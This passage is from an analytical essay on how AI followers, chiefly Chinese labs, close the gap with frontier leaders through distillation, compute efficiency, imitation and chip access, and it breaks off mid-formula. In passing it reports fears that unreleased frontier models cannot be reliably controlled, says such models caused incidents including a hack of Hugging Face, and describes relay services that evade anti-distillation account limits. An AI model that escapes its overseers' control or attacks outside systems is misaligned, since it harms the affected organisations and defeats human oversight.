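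祁 argues that the new tests reveal gaps that older benchmarks missed, especially in complex coding and long autonomous work. The AA-Briefcase result only partly supports this, because Kimi does well on that test, which is also long and private. Some of the gap may close once followers train for the new kinds of task.

### Facts that need many parameters

Small models, including distilled ones, tend to do worse at recalling facts than at reasoning. This is because a model has to store unrelated facts separately, while a method such as checking each step of a calculation works on many problems.

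Moonshot improved recall partly by building a much bigger model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.04 trillion for its predecessor, K2.5. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly on a test of factual recall, up from 33% for K2.5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of declining to answer, up from 39%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 26% of all questions to 28%, despite the better recall.

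The extra size is expensive. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from 32 billion in K2.5, so training on the same text takes over three times as much compute. At four bits per parameter, K3 also fills 1.4 terabytes of memory.

However, a small model can do well on a broad index. According to Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the August version of the Intelligence Index. That was one point below both GLM-5.2, which is 28 times larger, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that is 63 times larger. The total score doesn't show how many facts the small model knew, but most of what the index measured evidently didn't require trillions of parameters.

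A small model can also look up facts, which the recall test doesn't allow. Stored knowledge probably matters most when a model has to make a connection it wouldn't have searched for.

### Long tasks and places to practise them

A model must attempt long tasks many times to learn them through reinforcement learning, and each attempt can be expensive. In AISI's network test, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, eight training attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks would cost $680,000, $368,000 or $9,500, respectively. A developer running its own model would pay less than the list price per attempt, but it would probably need many more attempts.

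The practice environments may cost more than the attempts. AISI's experts built a network of about 20 machines, with weaknesses arranged so that each step of the attack makes the next possible. If a specialist took a week to build such a network and charged $3,000, a thousand networks would cost $3 million. Distillation doesn't remove this cost, because the follower's model still has to practise.

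Followers have nevertheless made rapid progress on some long tasks. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 scored 1543 in July on AA-Briefcase, a test that allows a model up to 500 turns per task. That was 727 points above K2.6 and just below the 1574 scored by Fable 5, which had been out for five weeks.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot then made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3 further. K3.1 Pro scored 1672 on the revised rating scale, up from K3's 1496 and level with Fable 5.1. On the usual Elo scale, a 176-point difference means that K3.1 Pro would win about 73% of comparisons with K3. Moonshot made this gain in three months without pre-training a new model.

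The length of a task therefore doesn't by itself prevent a follower from catching up. Grading may partly explain the contrast with cyberattacks. Two of the three parts of an AA-Briefcase rating compare the analysis and presentation of finished work, so an incomplete answer can still earn credit, whereas an attack stops at the first step the model can't complete. K3 was also slower, averaging nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

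### Reliability that ordinary scores miss

Developers can easily raise a model's scores by training it in environments that closely resemble public tests, as Cloutier and colleagues warn, so a model may make more mistakes on unfamiliar work than its scores suggest.

Stricter grading makes small differences in reliability visible. In GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Kimi K3 passed 22.0%. If all criteria were equally hard and independent, the success rate on each would be

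0.332^(1/12.75) ≈ 91.7% for Astra and 0.220^(1/12.75) ≈ 88.8% for Kimi.

A gap of three percentage points per criterion thus becomes a gap of eleven points in finished tasks. The per-criterion gap may matter more to a company that has to check every document anyway, but the gap in finished tasks matters more to one that wants to use the output without checking it.

Followers don't always do worse under strict rules. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, on private tasks and gives no credit if a model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Kimi K3 took first place in July with 53%. Followers seem able to train for reliability in a particular kind of work, but success in one area is weak evidence about others.

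### Users and products

A company with many users can see which tasks they attempt and where its model fails. It can also build software around its model, and rivals can't copy that software by matching a benchmark score. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher on tests than Claude Opus 4.5 but wasn't better to use. They attribute Anthropic's advantage largely to Claude Code, the software that lets its models work as programming agents. They estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025.

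This example compares two leaders, but followers can also have valuable users. Cursor made its largest gains on tasks that resemble its customers' work. ByteDance owns TikTok and popular video-editing software, and 祁 considers its Seedance models among the best in the world for generating video. He sees the company's knowledge of how people make and watch videos as a structural advantage, although no public evidence shows that it trained Seedance on users' videos.

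User data is hard to copy, but it helps whichever company has the relevant users, so a developer that leads in general capability can be a follower in video.

### The compute to serve many users

A company that can train a model may not have enough chips to run it for millions of people. A few days after the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis measured 38.6 minutes per index task on Moonshot's own service, and about 5% of requests apparently failed. Moonshot also sold a faster version that took 16.3 minutes and cost 20% more per task. These figures don't prove that Moonshot was short of chips, since long answers or early technical problems can also slow a service.

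Releasing a model's weights lets its developer avoid much of this cost because other companies can supply the chips. Eleven providers offer Kimi K3, for example. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. An open model's capabilities can therefore spread widely even if its developer has few chips, though the developer may earn less from the model.

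Serving capacity is hardly a barrier to using a dangerous capability, because an attacker doesn't need to serve millions of users. Epoch AI estimates that producing six working browser exploits takes about $6,000 of computing.

### Why reasoning did not stay exclusive

OpenAI's o1 led the ECI for only a little over three months, according to Epoch AI, though reasoning had looked like a lasting advantage when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. o1's lead was the second-longest on record, after GPT-4's, which lasted roughly a year.

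None of the barriers above applied strongly to reasoning in mathematics and programming. Followers already had capable base models, and practice tasks were cheap to make because a computer could check many of the answers. They could reproduce o1's method without its users or serving capacity. GPT-4, however, had required an unusually large training run for its time, so rivals couldn't match it just by seeing that it worked. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4 is only suggestive, because far fewer companies were trying to catch up in 2023.

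A model could also match the scores without matching everything users wanted. Cloutier and colleagues claim, surely too strongly, that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but they consider the open models of 2026 far more useful.

### Telling a resistant capability from a new one

A capability is hard to copy if matching it remains slow or expensive even after followers know how. If the main obstacle was discovering the method, the capability was merely new. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what a follower would still have to buy if the leader published its method in full.

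Researchers can use lags to test whether a capability resists matching or was only new, if they measure the lags at more than one level of the capability and on tasks the followers couldn't train for. Suppose the usual lag is four months, and a leader reaches one level in January and a higher one in June. If a follower reaches the first in September and the second in October, its lag has fallen from eight months to four, so the capability was probably only new. If the second level also takes eight months, the capability is probably resistant. Costs also matter, because a follower might keep the lag short by spending as much as the leader did.

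Reasoning was new by this criterion, and long office projects appear to have been too. Factual recall is hard to match cheaply in small models, because knowing how a larger model learned its facts doesn't make room for them in a smaller one. Serving capacity is also hard to match cheaply when a company keeps its weights private.

Cybersecurity is harder to classify. The lag AISI measured has shortened since 2025, as one would expect of a new capability, but it was still larger for long attacks than for short tasks. AISI also warned that its results can't be used to predict whether followers will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. One measurement isn't enough to classify furniture assembly.

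The coding and science gaps on version 5 are also too recent to classify. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so an open-weight model that matches its score of 58 by February 2027 would be about five months behind. If none has matched it by summer 2027, and the tests haven't changed again, there will be a much stronger case that these capabilities are hard for followers to match.

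## The argument that catching up is cheaper than leading

The argument has four premises:

1. A follower avoids much of the cost of discovery, because the leader has already found out what works.
2. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls fast once someone has reached that level.
3. A follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models.
4. These savings help followers more than leaders.

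If all four hold, followers can catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost. The first three alone support only the weaker conclusion that reaching a given level later is cheaper than reaching it first. But the leader keeps advancing too, and if it saves as much as its followers do, it can spend the savings on staying ahead.

There is good evidence that matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. The compute needed to do so has recently fallen roughly tenfold a year, and followers have saved money by using published methods and rivals' outputs. It is much less clear that followers benefit more than leaders, because leaders can use most of the same algorithms, papers and chips.

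### Wider access and a moving leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs need not erode a lead. They measure efficiency in money, so their measure covers cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. If a developer invests i dollars, the hardware provides f_h(i) operations, and the algorithms turn those operations into a performance of

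p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a model to recognise photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the leader's, buys higher performance.

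Suppose a leader spends $1 billion a year on training and a follower spends $100 million. Suppose also that spending ten times as much adds 10 points on some index, and that both become ten times more efficient at training each year.

| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Cost of scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | $100 million |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | $10 million |
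| 3 | 130 | 120 | $1 million |

The cost of scoring 100 falls by a factor of 1,000 in three years, and from year 1 the follower pays a tenth of what the leader paid for the same score. Catching up to any fixed score is cheap, but the follower always remains 10 points and one year behind the leader.

An advantage that only the follower has would narrow the gap. If the follower can train on the leader's outputs and so needs a third of the compute, its score rises by 10 × log₁₀ 3, or about 4.8 points. The gap falls to 5.2 points and stays there. To close it, the follower needs a saving that the leader doesn't share and that is as large as the leader's advantage in spending, which is tenfold here.

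Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency gains, and that each can use only models it has trained itself. But leaders' spending is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If the leader in the example quadrupled its budget every year and the follower's stayed flat, the gap would grow by 6 points a year.

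Developers also don't benefit equally from efficiency gains. Leaders keep some discoveries secret, and a few large companies design their own chips, which they probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. But open-weight models let followers use capabilities they could not afford to train. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that efficiency gains do not erode leads "in any straightforward way", and that it is far from clear how competition will develop.

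The two effects also matter for dangerous capabilities. In the example, if a score of 100 is enough to automate serious cyberattacks, the follower can automate them after a year, when the leader's model scores 110. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding weaknesses in software before others exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

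### When a lead stops mattering

Leaders can lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that task has almost nothing left to gain while followers can still improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues more broadly that the returns to extra compute will diminish so strongly that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability.

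The same three researchers helped write a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), in which the conclusion depends on how capability is measured. The paper compares a developer whose compute spending grows exponentially with one whose spending is fixed, while both benefit from better algorithms and hardware. It proves that the gap shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit.

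Without an upper limit, and if the measure grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fortyfold a year and the follower's tenfold. On a measure equal to log(log C), the gap settles at

ln(ln 40 / ln 10) ≈ 0.47

and never closes. The capability score in the Rosetta Stone paper rises with log C, which grows faster than log(log C), so on that scale the leader would keep pulling further ahead.

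A follower can therefore seem to be catching up by one measure of an ability but not by another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute reduces errors by a factor of about 1.43. If the leader gets 10% of answers wrong, a follower with a tenth of the compute gets about 14.3% wrong. Once efficiency has improved 90-fold for both, their error rates are 5% and 7.1%. The difference in accuracy has halved, from 4.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but the follower still makes 43% more errors than the leader.

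Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between a leader's model and a follower's. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable number of errors, so this engineer keeps benefiting from a stronger model.

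These results concern the long run, and the gap may take many years to close even on a measure with a limit. Users also tend to move on to harder tasks once the old ones become routine, much as testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy. In some markets, a small lead is worth a lot no matter how close both sides are to the limit. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and court cases, where the reward goes to whoever does better than the opponent.

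### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI's Anson Ho examined whether a company with a tenth of a leader's compute can make up the difference. Such a company could invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models to train its own. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps the leader.

Ho sees no reason to expect followers to invent faster than leaders. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, some methods save more compute in large runs, and leaders can pay more for researchers. Modern language models built on Transformers, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Ho admits that these discoveries may not have required much compute, but considers it significant that companies with plenty of it made them. This is weaker evidence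 than it looks, because those companies also had many of the field's best researchers, so compute may not have been the reason for their success.

Copying is quick, but leaders also copy followers and hire people from companies and universities with less compute. Ho also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in rivals' research spending would raise the firm's value by roughly 60–100%. As Ho points out, market value is not compute, but a gain of that size doesn't suggest that copying can replace ten times the compute.

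Training on a stronger model's outputs favours followers more clearly, since the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. But the several-fold saving Ho expects is too small to close a tenfold gap. In the two-developer example, even a fivefold saving leaves the follower 3 points behind.

Ho thinks the three routes narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning might be an exception. He calls his evidence limited, and its most important number, the saving from using a rival's outputs, is a weak guess. But his conclusion fits the record of the past few years. He thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has probably not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

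That stability is to be expected if most savings help both sides equally, but it could also arise if followers had an efficiency advantage that leaders kept offsetting by spending more. If leaders stopped increasing their budgets, the gap would stay the same in the first case, and followers would close it in the second. Ho also warns that leaders may soon be able to use more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which would widen the capability gap even at a constant compute ratio.

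### How much discovery followers avoid

Denain and Wu looked in companies' accounts for signs that followers save on discovery. If followers can learn what works from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. The spending-based shares given earlier imply the following amounts.

| Company | Other research compute per $1 of final runs | Cost of the whole programme for a run of the same price, relative to OpenAI |
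|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $9.40 | 100% |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | $7.10 | 78% |
| MiniMax | $3.40 | 42% |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, still had to pay for experiments despite copying. For each dollar of final training, MiniMax spent much less on experiments than OpenAI did, as the argument predicts. But Z.ai's ratio is fairly close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's is similar to Z.ai's if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars for each are wide.

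The data on older industries are better. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examines what it cost to legally copy 48 new products, using figures from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what copying the other 14 would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost an average of 65% of what the innovator had spent and took 70% of the time.

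Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent. In many of these cases, the innovator had practical know-how from long experience with related products, which patents don't reveal and outsiders can't easily get. Patents raised the cost of copying the products they covered only modestly, by a median of 11%. Competitors copied about 60% of the patented innovations within four years (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*).

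A saving of 35% supports the premise that followers avoid some of the cost of discovery, but with that saving alone, a company would need 65% of a leader's budget to match it, not 10%. AI followers probably save more than 35%. Mansfield counted factories and marketing in the cost of imitation, and an imitator can't avoid those, so the saving on research alone may have been larger. An AI developer can also use a rival's product to help design a copy, which a chemical firm can't do, and the compute needed to copy a model falls far faster than the cost of most industrial equipment.

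The time ratio counts the imitator's time from the start of its own research, not from the launch of the innovator's product. If a product took three years to develop and the imitator began on launch day, the copy would appear 2.1 years later. Followers in AI often match a model within months of its release, which suggests that they were already working on similar ideas.

### Research as the price of copying

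Followers may need their own researchers even if every important idea leaks. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and use it. They show that leaks can encourage research, since a firm that does its own can learn more from what others reveal. Economists had traditionally expected leaks to discourage research, because rivals share the benefits without paying for it.

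Cohen and Levinthal's argument gives another explanation for the large experiment budgets at MiniMax and Z.ai. Ho treats the spending as a sign that copying leaves a lot of work undone, but much of it could be the cost of copying itself. Cursor, for example, had to run its own test when published advice conflicted. The companies' accounts don't separate spending on copying from spending on new ideas, but under either explanation, a follower that cut its research would learn less from the leader.

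Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, use a simple model to describe how a country catches up with the most productive economies:

growth = μ_n(γ − 1) + μ_m(1/a − 1).

Here a is the country's productivity as a share of the frontier's. The first term is growth from the country's own innovation, which happens with intensity μ_n and multiplies productivity by γ. The second is growth from imitation, which happens with intensity μ_m. For a country at half the frontier's productivity, 1/a − 1 equals 1. A country at 90% has less left to copy. Its value is 0.11, so the same imitation effort adds a ninth as much growth.

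The equation also works as a rough model of two companies. In an invented example, the leader's productivity grows 50% a year, the follower's own innovation adds 10%, and μ_m is 0.5. To grow as fast as the leader, the follower needs another 40% from imitation, which it gets when its productivity is about 56% of the leader's. At that level it keeps pace but gets no closer. To stay at 90%, it would need about 44% growth from its own innovation, almost as much as the leader achieves.

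Being far behind isn't always an advantage, either. Aghion and Jaravel discuss models in which a country that is too far behind lacks the skilled people to use new knowledge and falls further back. The same may apply to AI developers. A small team may not be able to reproduce a rival's method even from a full description, while a company with several hundred experienced researchers can make use of a brief hint.

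### The case for followers

One counterargument is that scarcity makes followers more inventive. A company that can't buy more compute has a strong reason to use what it has efficiently, and DeepSeek's memory-saving attention method is one result. Ho adds that when a risky method fails, it costs less in a small training run. If the method has a one in five chance of ruining the run, the expected loss is $200 million on a $1 billion run and $20 million on a $100 million run.

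However, the gain from a successful gamble also grows with the size of the run, so the gamble is equally good for both companies relative to their budgets. A leader has more reason to be careful if a failed run would delay a product that brings in most of its revenue. It can first try the idea in a smaller run, which may cost a tiny part of its budget.

A follower benefits more reliably from the leader's failed experiments. Suppose ten ideas look promising, each costs $20 million to test properly, and only one works. A leader that tests them all pays $200 million. A follower that knows which one worked pays $20 million, and one that can only narrow the list to three pays up to $60 million. The leader can't save money this way because nobody has tested the ideas before it. But it learns why the other nine failed, which may help it choose better next time.

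Overtaking is the most important possibility, because a company that had caught up cheaply would then take the lead. Suppose the leader scores 120, the follower scores 115, and a new method adds 10 points. If the follower finds the method first, it moves ahead with 125. A follower that starts at 105 would reach only 115, still behind the leader. Ho therefore thinks copying matters, because although it can't take a company past the leader, it brings the company close enough for its own next idea to do so.

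The follower's lead may be short, because its discovery might spread as quickly as OpenAI's reasoning method did. Once the old leader copies the method, it scores 130 and is 5 points ahead again. To stay ahead, the follower would have to use its time in the lead to win customers and investors and buy enough compute to change the ratio.

A leader's chance of being overtaken also depends on the number of followers. Suppose a leader spends ten times as much on research as each of five followers. If the chance of finding the next big method is proportional to spending, there is a one in three chance that a follower finds it first. If research has diminishing returns, so that the chance is proportional to the square root of spending, the followers' combined chance rises to 61%. The leader could then be likely to lose its place, even though each follower has only about a 12% chance of finding the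 method first. The followers' odds would be lower if some methods can be discovered only in large runs, and reasoning, the largest recent change of method, came from a leader.

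## Measures that raise the cost of catching up

Leaders and governments control some of what makes catching up cheap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) trace the abilities of Chinese models to two sources. One is China's own compute, talent and data. The other is the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. Restrictions mainly limit the second source, so their effect depends on how much a follower relied on it.

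In late 2026 the American government and American AI companies tightened several restrictions at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this as a clampdown on tactics Chinese developers have long used. The evidence so far points to delays of months.

### Making outputs harder to copy

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives followers of worked solutions, and blocking suspicious accounts limits how many answers they can collect. OpenAI and Google already hid the full reasoning by default. According to 祁, Anthropic has added technical measures against mass collection of Claude's reasoning.

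These defences seem to have had some effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who told Reuters that the defences had slowed the company's work. Z.ai also missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on better safeguards. The new chip rule probably explains little of the delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. The model's size could also have contributed, as GLM-5.5 is four times the size of Z.ai's existing base model.

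Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A defence by two companies therefore sets a follower back only by the difference between their models and the next-best teacher. Suppose the best teacher cuts the compute needed to a third and the substitute cuts it to half. The follower then needs 1.5 times as much compute as before, which takes about two months to make up if catch-up progress is tenfold a year. Losing every teacher would set it back almost six months.

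Followers can also get round account limits. SCSP describes "transfer stations", relay services that pass requests to an American model and hide where they came from. Not everyone who uses a relay is distilling, so blocking one also cuts off ordinary users. Followers can also switch to new models quickly. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Answers collected before a ban remain useful afterwards. According to AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

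When a developer hides a model's reasoning, honest users can't check how the model reached its answer, and outside researchers lose a way to look for deception.

Some observers, such as Beren Millidge, think the leading Chinese developers could do without distillation. If so, each follower should be delayed only once. If the lag kept growing with each new model, that would suggest the defences do lasting damage, though the trend could have other causes. Prices would be more direct evidence. If relays started charging much more for access to Claude, or Chinese developers spent much more on human-written solutions, that would suggest model outputs had become scarce.

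### Keeping the strongest models internal

Followers can't distil a model they can't query. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources and says many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. They worry that nobody can reliably control the models, so any delay to followers would be a side effect.

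Some favour a compromise in which companies sell products built on a frontier model, for instance in science or mathematics, but keep the model in-house. Followers would then see finished work but couldn't send the model a million prompts.

Withholding a model doesn't hide what it can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so rivals know that such a model is possible and have a reason to pursue one.

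The leader can meanwhile use the model to develop the next one. 祁 cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably in large part because the company uses AI in its own research. The estimate is uncertain, and 祁 doesn't think it shows that American companies have gained a permanent advantage. But if the estimate is roughly right, withholding a model keeps followers from learning from it while the leader retains most of the research benefit.

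A leader loses revenue by delaying the sale of its models. Suppose it waits eight months after finishing each model, and a follower matches each one five months after the leader finishes it. The follower then has the best model on the market for three months, unless being unable to train on the unreleased model's outputs slows it by at least three months.

Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny, because independent testers can examine an internal model only by invitation. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company may slow down or hold back even when costly. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

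The usual lag figures compare only public models, so they can't show whether withholding a model slows followers. A better test would measure the lag from the date the leader finished training. If followers took longer to match withheld models than promptly released ones, withholding would be slowing them down.

### Methods, weights and research secrets

When a leader stops publishing its methods, followers have to fund more of their own research. The largest American companies already publish little about training, so they have little left to withhold. Followers now learn a great deal from Chinese developers, universities and institutes such as Ai2, and an American company can't stop those groups from publishing. Keeping o1's training method secret didn't protect its lead for long either.

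A wider retreat from publishing would hurt leaders too, because they adopt their rivals' methods and benefit from outside corrections like those to GRPO.

Companies' accounts could show whether secrecy works. If the ratio of followers' spending on experiments to their spending on final training runs rose towards OpenAI's, they would probably be repeating more of the leaders' experiments. However, more ambitious research of their own would also raise the ratio.

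Stealing the leader's weights would save a follower far more than learning a published method, because the follower could run the leader's model without training anything. It could also use that model's full output probabilities to train a model of its own. Protecting weights does not change the ordinary cost of catching up, but it prevents theft from reducing that cost to almost nothing.

A frontier model's size makes it slower to steal. Copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second and over four months at one megabit per second, so a strict limit on outgoing data gives a company more time to notice a theft. Such a limit doesn't protect research secrets, because a training recipe may fit on a few pages or in a departing employee's memory.

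Security can also slow the leader. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to add more security. If followers are no slower as a result, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month.

The American government has dropped its export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The classification came from a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had said it would not enforce, so little changes in practice. Export licences are in any case a weak defence against theft. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's security works, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. Hiring specialists to try to steal the weights would test that security better than waiting for a copy to appear.

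### The November rule on remote access to chips

Chip controls raise the cost of all the computing a follower does, including experiments and reinforcement learning. Earlier American rules restricted shipments to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) says it designed a new rule to prevent such rentals.

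Since 19 November, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The same applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it counts linked data centres as one. It also applies if a data centre begins serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips.

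The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

At a quarter of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform

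750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9 × 10^17

operations per second. Repeating Kimi K2's pre-training, at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, would take them about six months. Training the larger Kimi K3 on the same amount of text would take about 20 months. The threshold thus leaves room for experiments and smaller models, but hardly for a competitive flagship. A developer could rent chips at several sites, but linking them for one large run would bring them under the joint limit.

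Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The full effect will therefore not appear until later in 2027.

Moonshot has a lot to lose, because Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive in developing Kimi K3. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all overseas access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. This is a worst case because Moonshot may keep some capacity under licence or below the threshold. It is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

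Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Slower releases alone could produce a lag of that size. A developer that releases one model a year, each three months behind at release, will be nine months behind on average. That would be much longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag in early December, but only two months longer than the Chinese average from 2023 to 2025. Smaller updates and models from other Chinese developers could fill some of the longer gaps between releases. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size.

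### Chinese chips and the longer term

The main argument against chip controls is that they encourage China to build its own supply. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the new restrictions to reduce access in the short term and strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop advanced chips. Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

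Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two possible American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of that available to Chinese companies.

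| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

These figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. If strict controls made Chinese production grow fast, and looser ones would have kept it slow, the gap would be fivefold in 2030 either way, but wider in 2027 under strict controls. After 2030, however, strict controls would have left China with its own chip industry, and American controls would have much less effect. The case for strict controls is therefore strongest for people who think the next few years will be decisive.

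A wider compute gap causes a fairly modest delay. Widening the gap from 7× to 12× leaves Chinese developers with about 1.7 times less compute relative to American ones. They need about three months to make up that difference if catch-up progress is tenfold a year, and about six months if it is threefold. This assumes that the national ratio also holds between the leading companies.

American companies such as Nvidia also lose Chinese sales under the controls, and data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent of a B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19, according to The Business Times. If lost Chinese demand is part of the reason, the controls are also making compute slightly cheaper for the leading AI developers.

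These measures don't work without enforcement. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on seven firms in Southeast Asia, including the Singapore company Megaspeed, which it had been investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

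Kimi K4 will be an early test of the rule. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual interval K4 would be due around January 2027. A release around then would be weak evidence about the rule's effect, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before the February deadline. If K4 slips to mid-2027 while Z.ai keeps releasing strong models trained on Chinese chips, the likely cause is the loss of rented compute. If both companies are late, better distillation defences or the difficulty of training larger models could explain the delays equally well. The strongest evidence that the rule is working would come from the flagships after K4, if the compute used to train them stopped growing while American training runs got larger.

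## Simple models of how long a lead lasts

If the compute needed to match a model falls fast enough, even a large compute gap delays a follower by only months. A short formula relates the gap to the delay, but it leaves out research and copying, either of which can change the delay a great deal.

### When a follower can afford to match the leader

Suppose the leader trains a model with compute C, and the follower has C/R, where R is the compute ratio. Each year, the compute needed to match the model falls by a factor a, the rate of catch-up progress, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor b. After T years, matching the model takes C/a^T and the follower has b^T × C/R. These are equal when

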